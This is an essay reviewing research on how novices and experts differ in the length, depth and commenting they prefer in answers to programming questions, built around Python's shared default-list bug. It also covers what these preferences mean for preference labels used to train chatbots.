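# How Expertise, First Language and Culture Shape the Answers People Want to Technical Questions

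## One question, several correct answers

People who ask a chatbot the same technical question can want different answers. Some want code to paste, some want the same code with comments, and some want to know what went wrong. Researchers in education, software engineering and machine learning have studied how these preferences vary with expertise, first language and culture. They have learned a fair amount about expertise, less about first language and least about culture. This matters to companies that build AI models because they train those models partly on people's choices between answers, and the people choosing have their own tastes and backgrounds.

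### The default-list question

Here is a small function in Python, a widely used programming language. Its author wants it to add an item to a list:

```python
def add(item, items=[]):
    items.append(item)
    return items
```

The `items=[]` sets a default value, an empty list that Python uses if the caller doesn't supply one. The call `add("milk")` returns `['milk']`, as the programmer expected, but the next call, `add("eggs")`, returns `['milk', 'eggs']`. Why is `'milk'` still in the list?

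Python programmers have been asking this question for a long time. The official Python tutorial has a warning about it in *More Control Flow Tools*. In the blog post *Say it again*, Batchelder (2023) recalls explaining the same puzzle "countless times".

One correct answer is a two-line fix. Replace the first line of the function with these two and leave the rest alone:

```python
def add(item, items=None):
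    if items is None: items = []
```

Another correct answer makes the same repair, but with commented code and a sentence of reason:

```python
# None means that the caller gave no list.
def add(item, items=None):
    # In that case, start a new list.
    if items is None:
        items = []
    items.append(item)  # changes the caller's list, or the new one
    return items
```

The sentence might be: "Python makes the default list once, when it defines the function, so every call that gives no list shares it."

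A step-by-step explanation is correct too. This one follows the account in the Python documentation's *Function definitions*, an old page of the language reference:

1. Python reaches the `def` line and runs it. That creates the function, but the indented code below does not run yet.
2. While running the `def` line, Python works out the default value `[]`. The result is one empty list, which Python keeps with the function.
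3. `add("milk")` supplies no list, so `items` refers to the list that Python kept. The `append` line puts "milk" into it.
4. `add("eggs")` supplies no list either. Python uses the same list again, and "milk" is still there.
5. To repair this, make the default `None` and create the list in the indented code (`if items is None: items = []`), which runs afresh at every call.

### Longer is not the same as deeper

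These answers differ in answer length, meaning the number of words and lines of code. They also differ in explanation depth, meaning how far the answer goes into why something works and how much it assumes the reader already knows.

A short answer can be deep. Batchelder's favourite explanation of the puzzle, "it's a value, not an expression", is six words long. An expression is a piece of code that Python works out to get a value. People who are confused by the default list think Python stores the expression `[]` and works it out again at each call, but it stores the resulting list. The six-word explanation is about as deep as an answer to this question needs to be, provided the reader knows what an expression is. In the comments under the post, one reader quibbled that a default is, strictly speaking, an expression, and another asked how to fix the example.

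A long answer can also be shallow. An answer that comments every line of code, for example by putting `# append the item to items` above `items.append(item)`, doubles the code's length without explaining what caused the bug.

Whether to comment the code is another separate choice. Figl, Kirchner and colleagues (2025) distinguish block comments, which fill their own lines above a piece of code, from inline comments, which sit at the end of a line, in *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow Posts*. The commented answer above has two block comments and one inline comment. A step-by-step explanation takes the reader through code or a procedure one operation at a time. It can do this without any depth, as in "open the file, find the line, replace it, save."

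An exchange on a Python mailing list shows how differently two knowledgeable people can answer the same person. In June 2013 a reader of the tutorial found its warning "strange and incomprehensible" and asked how Python retains the list. Herron (2013), in *Default Value*, replied mostly with code, an equivalent program that names the list outside the function to make it easier to see that the list is created only once. D'Aprano (2013), in the same thread, answered that the list is stored inside the function object, in an attribute called `__defaults__`. Both replies explain the mechanism, but D'Aprano's requires the reader to be comfortable with the idea that a function is an object that can hold data.

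A short warning may not be enough even for an experienced programmer. Segall (2016), who knew many programming languages and had taught the theory of them but was new to Python, complained on Python's bug tracker that the tutorial's warning was confusing and incomplete. "Novice" and "expert" are best understood as relative to the subject of the question.

### What a test can settle

A programmer can test the repair by calling `add("milk")` and then `add("eggs")`, and checking that the second call returns only `['eggs']`. The original function fails this test, but all three answers pass. No other test of the code would separate them, because they make the same repair and Python ignores comments. The explanations are all true, so checking their accuracy doesn't separate the answers either.

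Tests can still rule out bad answers. One reader of Batchelder's post proposed a fix that creates the list inside the function and drops the list parameter. It prints the right results for the example, but callers can no longer pass in their own list, and a test that tried to would expose the problem. When several good answers pass the tests, whoever chooses among them has to rely on a preference.

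*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) similarly separates preferences with a verifiably best solution (correctness, security and freedom from "code smells", which are signs of deeper trouble in a program) from those without one (efficiency, complexity and conciseness). Efficiency could arguably belong in either group, since timing a program measures its speed but can't show that no faster version exists.

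Even experts disagree a good deal about which of two correct answers is better. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,944 pairs of Python snippets that solve the same problem but differ in one respect, such as the amount of commenting. They recruited 73 people with computer science degrees and a background in software engineering, and three of them rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer one snippet) to 5 (strongly prefer the other). Two raters of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, and by 1.93 when the snippets differed in commenting.

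For comparison, two people who picked numbers from that scale at random would differ by 1.94 on average. The experts weren't necessarily guessing, because raters with firm but opposed tastes, such as one who always likes comments and one who never does, would also produce a large gap. Confusion about which snippet had more comments is unlikely to explain the gap, since the raters had to pass a test on that before they started. The study covers disagreement among experts only, so it offers no comparison with novices.

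*SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) scored 31 models on whether their code passed functional tests and whether it followed checkable instructions on matters such as style and documentation. It then compared the scores with ratings from LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, which had gathered over 800,000 votes on coding. A blend of the two scores matched the ratings better than either did alone, which suggests that voters respond to more than whether the code works. But the ratings measure models' average popularity, so they can't show which voters cared about what.

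### From one choice to a default answer

Developers turn these choices into training data. Suppose a model has written both the two-line fix and the step-by-step explanation. A labeler, who may be a person or another model, marks the better one, and the record of that choice is called a preference label.

Developers collect many labels and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers to predict which of two a labeler would choose. They then use those scores to train the chatbot, making high-scoring answers more likely. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes these steps in this order, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same two main parts, the reward model and the training that uses it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains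 that developers use labels instead of a precise rule for what people want from an answer because nobody can write one down.

Training of this kind shapes the model's default answer, which it gives when the user hasn't specified a level, length or style. Users can ask for something else, but they have to think to do so, and some resent having to. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked programmers how to improve a coding assistant, and one suggestion was to "get rid of all explanations and stick to code only" unless the user requests them.

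A preference label also leaves out most of the labeler's reasoning. If a labeler picks the commented answer over the two-line fix, nobody can tell from the choice alone whether they preferred its comments, its sentence of explanation or its length, or whether they had a beginner or a colleague in mind. Other labelers may choose differently, and then the method of combining the labels determines which preference prevails.

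### Preferring, finishing, learning

The answer a person prefers isn't always the one that helps most, because an answer can help in at least two ways, by finishing the task and by teaching. The two-line fix gets the person who wrote `add` back to work in seconds. But if they write `def log(message, seen={})` next week, they have made the same mistake with a changeable dictionary instead of a list, and they learned nothing from the fix.

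Mozannar and colleagues found that people can accept one model's suggestions much more often than another's without finishing their work much faster. They gave 243 participants, most of them students, a series of short coding tasks, with help from one of several models or with none. People without help took 400 seconds per task on average. Those with GPT-3.5 saved 78 seconds and those with CodeLlama-34b saved 64. Yet participants accepted 15% of the code completions from GPT-3.5 and only 5% of those from CodeLlama-34b. The time saving for CodeLlama-34b could be due to chance (p = 0.12), and both models are long out of date, so I would not rely on the exact numbers. But the results are still a reason not to treat acceptance as a measure of usefulness.

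People can also finish a task with AI help but learn less from it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers work with an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. According to the AI company Anthropic's account of the trial, the two groups took about the same time, but the developers with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while those without it averaged 67%.

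Other trials suggest the opposite. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students who had studied with AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a later test without it than a control group, which averaged 56.3%. A smaller gain remained after a week. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews both trials and suggests that the effect depends largely on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. In the trial with the positive result, the people who gained were mainly those who had the assistant explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they could no longer use it. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so perhaps the better learners were the ones who asked for explanations.

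A trial by Bastani and colleagues, which Fan also describes, avoids that problem by assigning the kind of help that about a thousand high-school mathematics students received. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor scored 48% higher on practice problems but 17% lower on a later unaided exam. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions scored 127% higher on practice problems, with no detectable loss on the exam. So the form of an answer can affect learning, at least in school mathematics, though it is less clear how far this applies to a programmer with a broken function.

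The answer people prefer may not be the one that teaches them best because, as Fan notes, practice that feels harder often produces learning that lasts longer. Which answer teaches best also depends on the learner. Guidance that helps a beginner can help an expert less or even hinder them, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect.

### When two groups disagree

Suppose novices and experts rate two of the answers to the default-list question from 1 to 7. The averages below are invented.

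| | Two-line fix | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Crossing difference** | | |
| Novices | 4 | 6 |
| Experts | 6 | 3 |
| **Difference of degree** | | |
| Novices | 4 | 6 |
| Experts | 5 | 5.5 |

In a crossing difference, the groups rank the answers in opposite order. The typical novice picks the step-by-step explanation and the typical expert picks the fix, so any single default disappoints one of them. In a difference of degree, the groups rank the answers in the same order but differ in how strongly they prefer the top one. The experts in the lower half of the table care much less than the novices do, but they still prefer the step-by-step explanation. Both groups would therefore choose it, because a choice between two answers depends only on which one rates higher.

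The word "typical" matters because many individual experts may prefer the fix when the average lead is only half a point. A few people with strong preferences can also tip a group's average toward one answer when most of the group prefers the other. The finding that "novices value explanation more than experts do" fits both halves of the table, so a reader needs the ratings themselves to tell whether one default could suit both groups.

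Figl and colleagues found that novices (people with at most a year of programming experience) and experts both, on average, rated code with block comments most helpful, followed by code with inline comments and then code without comments. On a 7-point scale, the novices' averages were 5.60, 4.70 and 4.07, and the experts' were 5.48, 5.10 and 4.39. Block comments led inline comments by 0.90 points among novices and by 0.38 among experts. The averages are rough because only 30 of the 91 participants were novices, but they give no reason to expect the typical novice and the typical expert to prefer different comment styles.

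## Why the same explanation helps a beginner and slows an expert

Novices and experts liked the same style of comment in the study by Figl and colleagues. But when psychologists measure what people learn, they often find that detailed guidance helps beginners and hinders people who already know the subject. The usual explanation comes from cognitive load theory, which concerns how much a person can keep in mind at once.

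### What an expert sees in one line

Working memory holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. It can handle only a few new items at a time and soon loses them. Long-term memory has no practical limit and stores knowledge in organised patterns called schemas. A familiar schema takes up one place in working memory, however many details it contains. For example, people who know that 25 × 4 is 100 can work out 25 × 25 × 4 in their heads much more easily (Chartered College of Teaching, *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*).

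Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on a particular person's working memory. The repaired function contains the line `if items is None: items = []`. An experienced Python programmer has seen this line hundreds of times and reads it as one unit, roughly "start a new list unless the caller gave one". Someone in their second week of Python has to work out what `None` is, what `is` tests, and why the empty list has moved out of the first line. That may already be more than they can hold in working memory, and they also have to understand the bug.

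*Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) argues that guidance can stand in for the patterns a beginner lacks. People who have no pattern for a problem fall back on trial and error, which uses up the working memory they need for learning. A beginner with the faulty `add` function might rename the list, move the `return` line or restart the program, which seems to fix the bug until the second call. The step-by-step explanation ends the search by supplying the missing fact that Python makes the default list once, when it runs the `def` line.

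An expert already knows that fact. Reading it again takes time and, according to Kalyuga, working memory, because knowledgeable readers have to reconcile the guidance with what they know. An expert who reads that Python "keeps the list with the function" may stop to ask whether this means the `__defaults__` attribute or something else. Experts also can't safely skip the familiar steps, since they don't know which one might contain something new.

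"Expertise" has a narrow meaning in this research. Kalyuga uses it to mean fluency in one class of task, so even a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. According to Kalyuga, people who know part of a task do best with guidance on the unfamiliar parts and none on the rest. Segall, the experienced programmer who was new to Python, might have needed the sentence about when Python makes the list, but probably not the one saying that the indented code doesn't run until the function is called.

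### The expertise reversal effect

*The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviews the work that gave the effect its name. It concludes that teaching techniques that work very well with inexperienced learners can stop working, and can even do harm, when learners know more.

The Chartered College of Teaching describes a 2010 study by Oksa and colleagues that used extracts from Shakespeare. Novices learned more when each line came with a modern translation and explanatory notes, but Shakespeare experts learned more from the text alone. The experts who had the notes reported a higher mental load because they couldn't help checking the notes against their own interpretations.

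The ranking of the teaching methods reverses between novices and experts, but experts usually still outperform novices under either method. The reversal is often incomplete, especially when the gap in knowledge is small. For example, notes that help a novice may neither help nor harm a better-informed reader.

Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025) combined 60 studies, with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants, in *A cornerstone of adaptivity*. They measured the benefit of high support over low support as *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Learning and the Brain's post for teachers, *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, reports *d* = 0.505 for people with low prior knowledge and *d* = −0.428 for people with high prior knowledge. High support helped beginners slightly more than it hurt knowledgeable learners.

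If the scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner with high support did better than about 69% of beginners with low support. Among knowledgeable learners, the average person with high support did better than only about 33% of those with low support. In a class with equal numbers of beginners and knowledgeable learners, the two effects would nearly cancel out, so someone who looked only at the class average would conclude that the amount of support hardly mattered.

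The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. "High" and "low" are also relative for both support and knowledge, so you can't use the figures to work out how many lines of explanation a programmer with four years' experience should get.

It is less certain why experts learn less from detailed guidance than that they do. The guidance may overload them, or it may bore them. In another experiment that the Chartered College of Teaching describes, Nückles and colleagues gave psychology students prompts to help them write learning journals. The prompts helped at first. Later in the semester they made no difference to learning, but students who still received them were less motivated and put in less effort than students who didn't. The cause matters for chatbots because a bored reader can scroll past an explanation, while a reader who can't help checking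 it will spend effort on every line.

Another weakness of studies that sort people by prior knowledge is that the knowledgeable group may also be more interested or more able. Rey and Fischer (2013), in *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations*, avoided this by creating the difference in knowledge themselves. They randomly assigned 93 students to read either a plain introduction to statistical data analysis or one with added examples and illustrations, and treated the second group as the "experts". Half of each group then used a computer program with explanations, and the other half used it without them.

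The reversal appeared on the transfer test, which asks people to apply what they learned to new problems, but not on the retention test, which asks them to recall it. In the default-list example, retention would be remembering that Python makes a default value once, and transfer would be spotting the same fault in `def log(message, seen={})`. Programmers mostly need transfer. But this is one experiment with about 23 people in each condition, and students who get a better introduction aren't experts in the ordinary sense.

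Knowledgeable students may need help that gives them something to do, rather than less help. Tithi, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 155 computer science undergraduates practising logic proofs, which, like programming, require applying a system of rules in the right order. One group studied complete worked solutions, a second filled in missing parts using hints, and a third looked for planted errors. Both active groups did better on a later test than the group that only read. Filling in the gaps helped students with little prior knowledge, and fixing errors helped those with more.

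### Trials in programming courses

The evidence is thinner for programming tasks. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues, 2026) studied students in an online web development course. For each student and assignment, the system chose at random whether to answer faulty programs with the usual error messages alone or to add one of three kinds of feedback from the model GPT-4o. The percentages below, converted from the researchers' statistical estimates, compare each kind of feedback with error messages alone.

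| Feedback | What the student saw | Time to a correct solution | Number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Up to three problems, each with a fix and a reason | 11% less | 16% fewer |
| Single-issue | One problem, with a fix and a reason | 19% less | 9% fewer |
| Diagnostic | Up to three problems, with no fixes | 18% less | 18% fewer |

So the fullest feedback saved the least time. The researchers had designed the single-issue feedback for novices and the diagnostic feedback for advanced students, in line with the expertise reversal effect. They then compared 111 novices, who had less than three years' programming experience, with 38 advanced students, who had more.

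The predicted reversal didn't appear. Differences between the two groups in time saved could easily be due to chance. The one clear difference was in the number of attempts, and it was the opposite of what was predicted. Single-issue feedback cut attempts by about 20% for advanced students but by only about 4% for the novices it was meant for. Diagnostic feedback helped both groups about equally. But years of experience are a crude measure of knowledge, particularly the narrow kind the theory is about, and individual students varied more than the two groups did.

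The advantage of shorter feedback may also have had little to do with working memory. Part of the course taught technology newer than GPT-4o's training data, and some of the model's suggested fixes there were out of date. In that part, diagnostic feedback, which left out the fixes, cut attempts by about 20%, and general feedback cut them by 12%. On the older material, which the training data covered, diagnostic feedback cut attempts by about 16% and general feedback by about 21%. These estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that leaving out the fixes helped mainly when the fixes were wrong.

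What an explanation covers may matter too, even when its length stays the same. *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (Bernstein, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 971 first-year engineering students learning about recursion, where a function calls itself. Each student saw three GPT-4o explanations for each piece of code. In the generic version, all three came from the same request to explain the code. In the diverse version, one explained what the code did, one the underlying concept and one the program's goal.

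Students with the diverse explanations answered open-ended questions correctly more often than students with generic ones, by around 8 percentage points on each of the three programs. On the first program, 48% answered correctly, against 40% with generic explanations. After a correction for multiple tests, though, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.095). Multiple-choice scores didn't differ significantly, but almost everyone did well on those questions, which left little room for improvement. Bernstein and colleagues didn't measure how much the students already knew about recursion, so we can't tell from the trial whether beginners gained more than others.

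### Beginners with work to do

Most of this research measures learning, while a professional who asks for help often wants only to finish the task. Mihaylova and colleagues did measure speed, but among students whose task was to complete a course.

Beginners, too, often just want to finish the task. In the 1980s Carroll, a researcher at IBM, watched office workers teach themselves to use a word processor. They skipped pages, ignored the drills and tried to start typing letters. One of them said, "I want to do something, not learn how to do everything."

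In *The Minimal Manual*, Carroll, Smith-Kerker and colleagues (1987) rewrote a commercial training manual in 45 pages, less than a quarter of its original length. They removed the repetition, previews, reviews, practice drills and index, and added material, chiefly on how to recognise common mistakes and recover from them. Readers created their first document on page 7 instead of page 70.

The first test of the minimal manual took place in a simulated office with ringing phones, where 19 people who didn't know the system worked for up to three days. Those with the minimal manual needed 40% less learning time than those with the commercial manual and completed 2.7 times as many parts of the test tasks. The 2.7 figure is inflated because some people with the commercial manual ran out of time before the advanced tasks, but on the basic tasks alone the minimal group still completed 50% more.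 In a second experiment, with 32 office workers who had little or no computer experience, the minimal group completed 58% more. The two groups' scores on a test of how the system worked did not differ significantly, so there was no sign that people who used the shorter manual understood the system less well.

*Designing Minimal Computer Manuals from Scratch* reports a similar result from a later test of the same idea. Thirty beginners learned to use an e-mail program, and those given a manual with about 13% as many pages as the commercial one learned 30% faster.

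Carroll and colleagues' experiments can't show how much of this was due to brevity, because they changed the tasks and the help with errors at the same time as the length. *What kind of minimal instruction manual is the most effective* (Black, Carroll and McGuigan, 1987) came closer to showing this by comparing four manuals for a word processor. One stated only the essentials, one added practice, one added nonessential explanation, and one left readers to infer some of the essentials. People learned best with the last, especially on realistic tasks. Having something to work out helped them, as it helped the students who had to complete or correct logic proofs.

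Beginners did better with the shorter text of Carroll's minimal manuals, but this need not contradict the expertise reversal effect, because they were new only to the machine. They knew what a letter was and how to type one, and most had years of office experience. The word processor treated a blank line as a "carrier return control character", a phrase that meant nothing to a typist, so the minimal manual had a page called "Deleting blank lines". The researchers also added text where they saw people struggling, including almost half a page on naming documents, because people found it strange to name something they hadn't yet written.

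Cognitive load theory is compatible with this, because text irrelevant to the task takes up a beginner's working memory too. A beginner needs the missing piece of knowledge, which may take only a sentence. Someone answering the default-list question in Carroll's style might give the two-line fix, say that Python makes the default list only once, and tell the reader to call `add("milk")` and then `add("eggs")`. They might also say that if `'milk'` still appears in the second list, the reader should check that they replaced the `def` line.

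## What novices, students and professionals say they want

The trials above measured what people learned and how quickly they worked. Preference labels depend instead on what people like, which shows in what they rate highly, ask for and complain about. There is a fair amount of this evidence from students and much less from professionals. Most of it concerns explanations that differed in several ways besides length.

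### Short but complete

In *Comparing Code Explanations Created by Students and Large Language Models* (2023), Leinonen, Sarsa and colleagues asked first-year programming students at the University of Auckland to explain three short functions. Two weeks later, 954 students each rated four explanations from a pool written half by students and half by GPT-3, an early language model. They found GPT-3's explanations easier to understand, rating them 4.12 out of 5 on average against 3.75 for the students' explanations, although the two sets were about equally long. Models have improved so much since then that the students' remarks about what makes an explanation useful are now more relevant than these scores.

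The researchers analysed 100 of these remarks, chosen at random. Length came up in 40% of them, but the students didn't agree on an ideal. They mostly wanted a lot of information in few words, and one asked for something "nice and simple but still has a good amount of length". Students wanted a line-by-line explanation in 21% of the remarks, details such as variable names and the function's inputs and outputs in 36%, and definitions of terms in 8%.

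The ratings give a better idea of what this means in practice. One of the functions, `LargestValue`, finds the largest number in a list. These were the best-rated and worst-rated explanations of it from each source, ranked by their average for ease and accuracy:

| Explanation | Easy to understand (1–5) | Accurate (1–5) | Length (3 is ideal, 5 is much too long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's best: a paragraph that goes through the loop | 4.2 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
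| GPT-3's worst: one sentence stating the purpose | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Students' best: the inputs, then the loop | 4.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Students' worst: eight words stating the purpose | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

Students rated GPT-3's single sentence almost as easy to understand as its paragraph but less accurate, even though it was true. They seem to have marked it down for what it left out. Leinonen and colleagues point out that it added little the students couldn't guess from the function's name.

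The students also thought both of the best explanations were slightly too long. So people can find an answer longer than ideal and still rate it above a short one. Asking people about ideal length and asking them to choose between two answers can therefore give different results. But there were only four explanations, and they differed in depth as well as length.

All the raters were novices. Leinonen and colleagues suspect that students come to value shorter, more abstract explanations as they gain experience, but didn't test this. They also note that researchers who graded students' own explanations of code in earlier work typically gave more credit for a short statement of purpose than for a line-by-line account. However, those researchers were looking for signs of understanding, not choosing an explanation to learn from.

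A beginner would understandably want the line-by-line account, because many beginners struggle to read code. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 32 students from introductory courses short functions written by an AI model and asked them to predict what the functions would return. The students succeeded in only 32.5% of 160 tasks. Someone who struggles this much can paste the two-line fix for the default list but has to trust that it is right.

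More advanced students also value explanations. *Conversational AI as a Coding Assistant* (Akhoroz and Yildirim, 2025) surveyed 143 students in a university game development course. Among those who used AI for coding, 65% valued its clear explanations, 46% its examples or templates, and only 24% the speed of its solutions. Most used it for debugging (73%), while only 22% used it to generate code.

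When the survey asked what an ideal assistant would do, one student wanted "exact hints as opposed to general explanations". Another wanted errors explained in detail instead of "generic fixes". Both students were complaining that answers were too general. An answer about their own code might have satisfied either of them, whether it was short or long.

Of the 143 students in the survey, 31 said that they never used AI for coding, and some of these explained that they learned more by working through bugs themselves. Students like these might well want hints rather than solutions, but preference data would miss them because it comes from the votes and ratings of people who use chatbots.

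### Students and professionals at the same task

*In-IDE Generation-based Information Support with a Large Language Model* (Nam, Macvean and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which students and professionals used the same explanation tool. The researchers built it into a code editor using GPT-3.5. Users could highlight code to get a summary, press buttons for more about the library functions, concepts or usage examples, or type a question. Each of the 32 participants modified two unfamiliar Python programs, one with the tool and one with a web search engine, and had 20 minutes for each.

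The tool explained things only on request, so its logs give some idea of what people wanted. On average, each participant opened 4.76 summaries and asked 4.12 questions about highlighted code, plus 2.88 follow-up questions. They pressed the concepts button only 0.45 times and the usage-examples button 0.24 times. People with a deadline apparently preferred asking their own questions to reading ready-made lessons. The summary count may overstate interest in summaries, because Nam and colleagues suspect that some participants opened them mainly to give the model context for the next question.

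Participants disagreed about having separate buttons for separate kinds of information. One liked them because they saved reading a lot of text, and another would have preferred a simpler view. Programming experience was only one factor in how much people asked. Those who said they liked to learn from tutorials asked more follow-up questions than those who liked to tinker. People already familiar with AI tools also asked more.

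Nam and colleagues then split the participants by occupation, as a rough stand-in for experience. Professionals completed significantly more subtasks with the tool than with web search, but the students' gain was not statistically significant. The estimated benefit was 0.57 for professionals (standard error 0.22) and 0.29 for students (standard error 0.25). Nam and colleagues interpret these numbers as extra subtasks completed, but coefficients from the type of regression they name normally describe ratios, which would mean about 77% and 34% more subtasks.

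On either reading, the gap between the groups is 0.28, with a standard error of about 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance. A significant result in one group but not the other is weak evidence that the groups differ.

If the difference is real, the students' problem may have been how they used the answers. Nam and colleagues report that students tended to accept the model's code with little scrutiny, while professionals were better at debugging it and picking out the useful parts. This is better evidence of who benefits from help than of who wants long answers.

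*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026), a later survey, found a similar difference in how people treat the code an AI gives them. It covered 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals who were asked about "vibe coding", which means describing software to an AI and judging the result mainly by running it. The less experienced groups relied more on asking the AI again when something went wrong, and had more trouble understanding the code. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it. Non-developers were the only group in which anyone said they never checked.

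The non-developers were also the most likely to leave the coding entirely to the AI. So the people who would gain most from an explanation may include many who don't intend to read one. The survey relies on self-reports, and professionals may be embarrassed to admit that they skip checks.

*Explaining GitHub Actions Failures with Large Language Models* (Valenzuela-Toledo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison on length. GitHub Actions is a service that automatically builds and tests software, and a failed run can leave thousands of lines of log. The researchers asked developers to judge Llama 3's explanations of ten failures. Less experienced developers liked the context in the explanations, while more experienced developers preferred concise summaries.

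This is what cognitive load theory would predict, but only 31 of the 811 developers invited took part. About half had more than 11 years' experience, and only about ten had five years or less. Participants also saw only one explanation for each failure, so they never chose between a short version and a long one. An experienced developer who asks for concise answers might still choose a longer answer if shown both versions, much as the Auckland students preferred explanations they considered a little too long.

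### Copilot conversations

*Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) used a far larger sample, 25,033 English conversations with Microsoft's chatbot Bing Copilot from June 2024. Of these, 6,078 were about programming, and the rest covered subjects from business to biology. Every conversation had at least two messages from each side.

Nobody had asked the users how much they knew. Instead, the researchers had the model GPT-4-Turbo estimate it in three separate steps:

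1. It read only the user's messages and placed the user on a five-level scale from novice to expert.
2. It read only the chatbot's messages and placed the chatbot on the same scale.
3. It read only the chatbot's messages again and guessed the user's level from them. This gives an idea of the reader for whom the answers seemed suitable.

| Level | Users | Chatbot | Users, guessed from the chatbot's messages |
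|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 63.9% | 17.3% | 25.7% |
| Beginner | 12.6% | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| Intermediate | 16.7% | 1.7% | 37.2% |
| Proficient | 5.2% | 34.9% | 21.3% |
| Expert | 1.6% | 42.4% | 1.1% |

The chatbot rated higher than the user in 80.1% of conversations. Its answers seemed meant for someone more knowledgeable than the user in 57.4% of conversations, and for someone less knowledgeable in 4.2%.

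Palta and colleagues then used a model to predict users' satisfaction from the text of each conversation, on a scale from −100 to 100. They didn't use direct ratings. Predicted satisfaction was generally higher when the chatbot answered at the proficient or expert level, whatever the user's own level. It fell when the user knew more than the chatbot seemed to, and was already below zero when the user was one level ahead.

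This mattered mainly on complex tasks, which called for applying, analysing, evaluating or creating something. On these tasks, the correlation between satisfaction and the user's lead over the chatbot was −0.29, compared with −0.04 on simple tasks, which called only for remembering or understanding. The pattern was the same but weaker for answers that seemed to underestimate the user, with correlations of −0.15 on complex tasks and 0.02 on simple ones.

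However, novices, beginners, proficient users and experts all wrote more when the chatbot answered at their own level. So training a chatbot for satisfaction would lead it to give everyone expert-level answers, while training it for longer conversations would lead it to match each user's level.

Neither result supports strong conclusions. The data are correlational, as Palta and colleagues stress, and nobody varied the level of the answers to test its effect. The gap between user and chatbot explained only about 11% of the variation in satisfaction. Models produced all the main measures except the word counts, so a model's mistake in judging expertise could recur when it judges satisfaction. Three of the researchers checked the expertise labels by hand on 150 conversations. They agreed with the model at least 70% of the time, but only after reducing the five levels to three, because people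 found five too hard to tell apart.

The definitions of the levels are a more basic problem. The researchers described a novice as someone who may be vague or irrelevant or start from incorrect assumptions, and a beginner as someone who may make mistakes. Because they used the same descriptions for the chatbot, a poor answer could count as "novice" and a clear, accurate answer written for a novice could count as "expert". The step-by-step explanation of the default list, for example, might well have scored near the top.

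If that happened often, the preference for expert-level answers is partly a preference for good answers. The chatbot's scores give some reason to suspect it did, since 17.3% are at novice, 77.3% at proficient or expert, and only 5.4% in between. A chatbot that adjusted its explanations to different readers would probably have scored in the middle more often.

Word counts are also ambiguous, because a novice who writes more may be interested or may be repeating a question that the chatbot failed to answer. The length of an answer doesn't determine its level, as Batchelder's six words show.

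### Liked more, but not always more useful

*Beyond the Traceback* (Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju, August 2026) reports an experiment that measured both how people rated an explanation and whether it helped them. The researchers recruited 103 people online and gave each three attempts to fix the one bug in a short Python program.

The researchers sorted participants with eight multiple-choice questions about Python code and errors. Anyone with at least six correct answers counted as an expert and anyone with three or fewer as a novice. Participants in between counted as experts if they had five years of Python experience. This gave 65 experts and 38 novices.

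Each participant saw either Python's own error message or one of two rewrites by a small language model. Moraru (2025), in a thesis of the same title on the same experiment, gives the instructions for both rewrites. The short one was one paragraph of around 20–25 words that stated the cause and hinted at a fix. The longer one had three to five supportive sentences, starting with what the programmer had probably meant to do.

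Both experts and novices tended to rate the short message best, although Moraru had expected it to suit experts and the longer one to suit novices. Experts found the short message easier to understand than Python's own and better at helping them recognise the underlying error. Novices said its wording wasted less of their effort. Experts also rated the longer message as wordier than Python's own.

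The comparison between the two rewrites is less clear than this suggests, because most of the significant differences were between a rewrite and Python's message. Across all participants, the short rewrite scored significantly better than the longer one only for simpler vocabulary. Each participant saw only one message, so none of them compared the rewrites directly.

The repairs tell a different story from the ratings. These are the numbers of people who fixed the bug:

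| | Python's own message | Short rewrite | Longer rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 6 of 13 (46%) | 7 of 13 (54%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Experts | 15 of 22 (68%) | 18 of 22 (82%) | 19 of 21 (90%) |

None of the improvements over Python's own message was statistically significant. The experts did best with the longer message, although they preferred the short one. Moraru calls the experts' gain significant in the thesis's discussion, but the results don't support this. Fisher's exact test on the counts for Python's message and the longer rewrite gives p = 0.13. If the pattern held up in a larger trial, it would be evidence against the expertise reversal effect, since the extra guidance would have helped experts but not novices.

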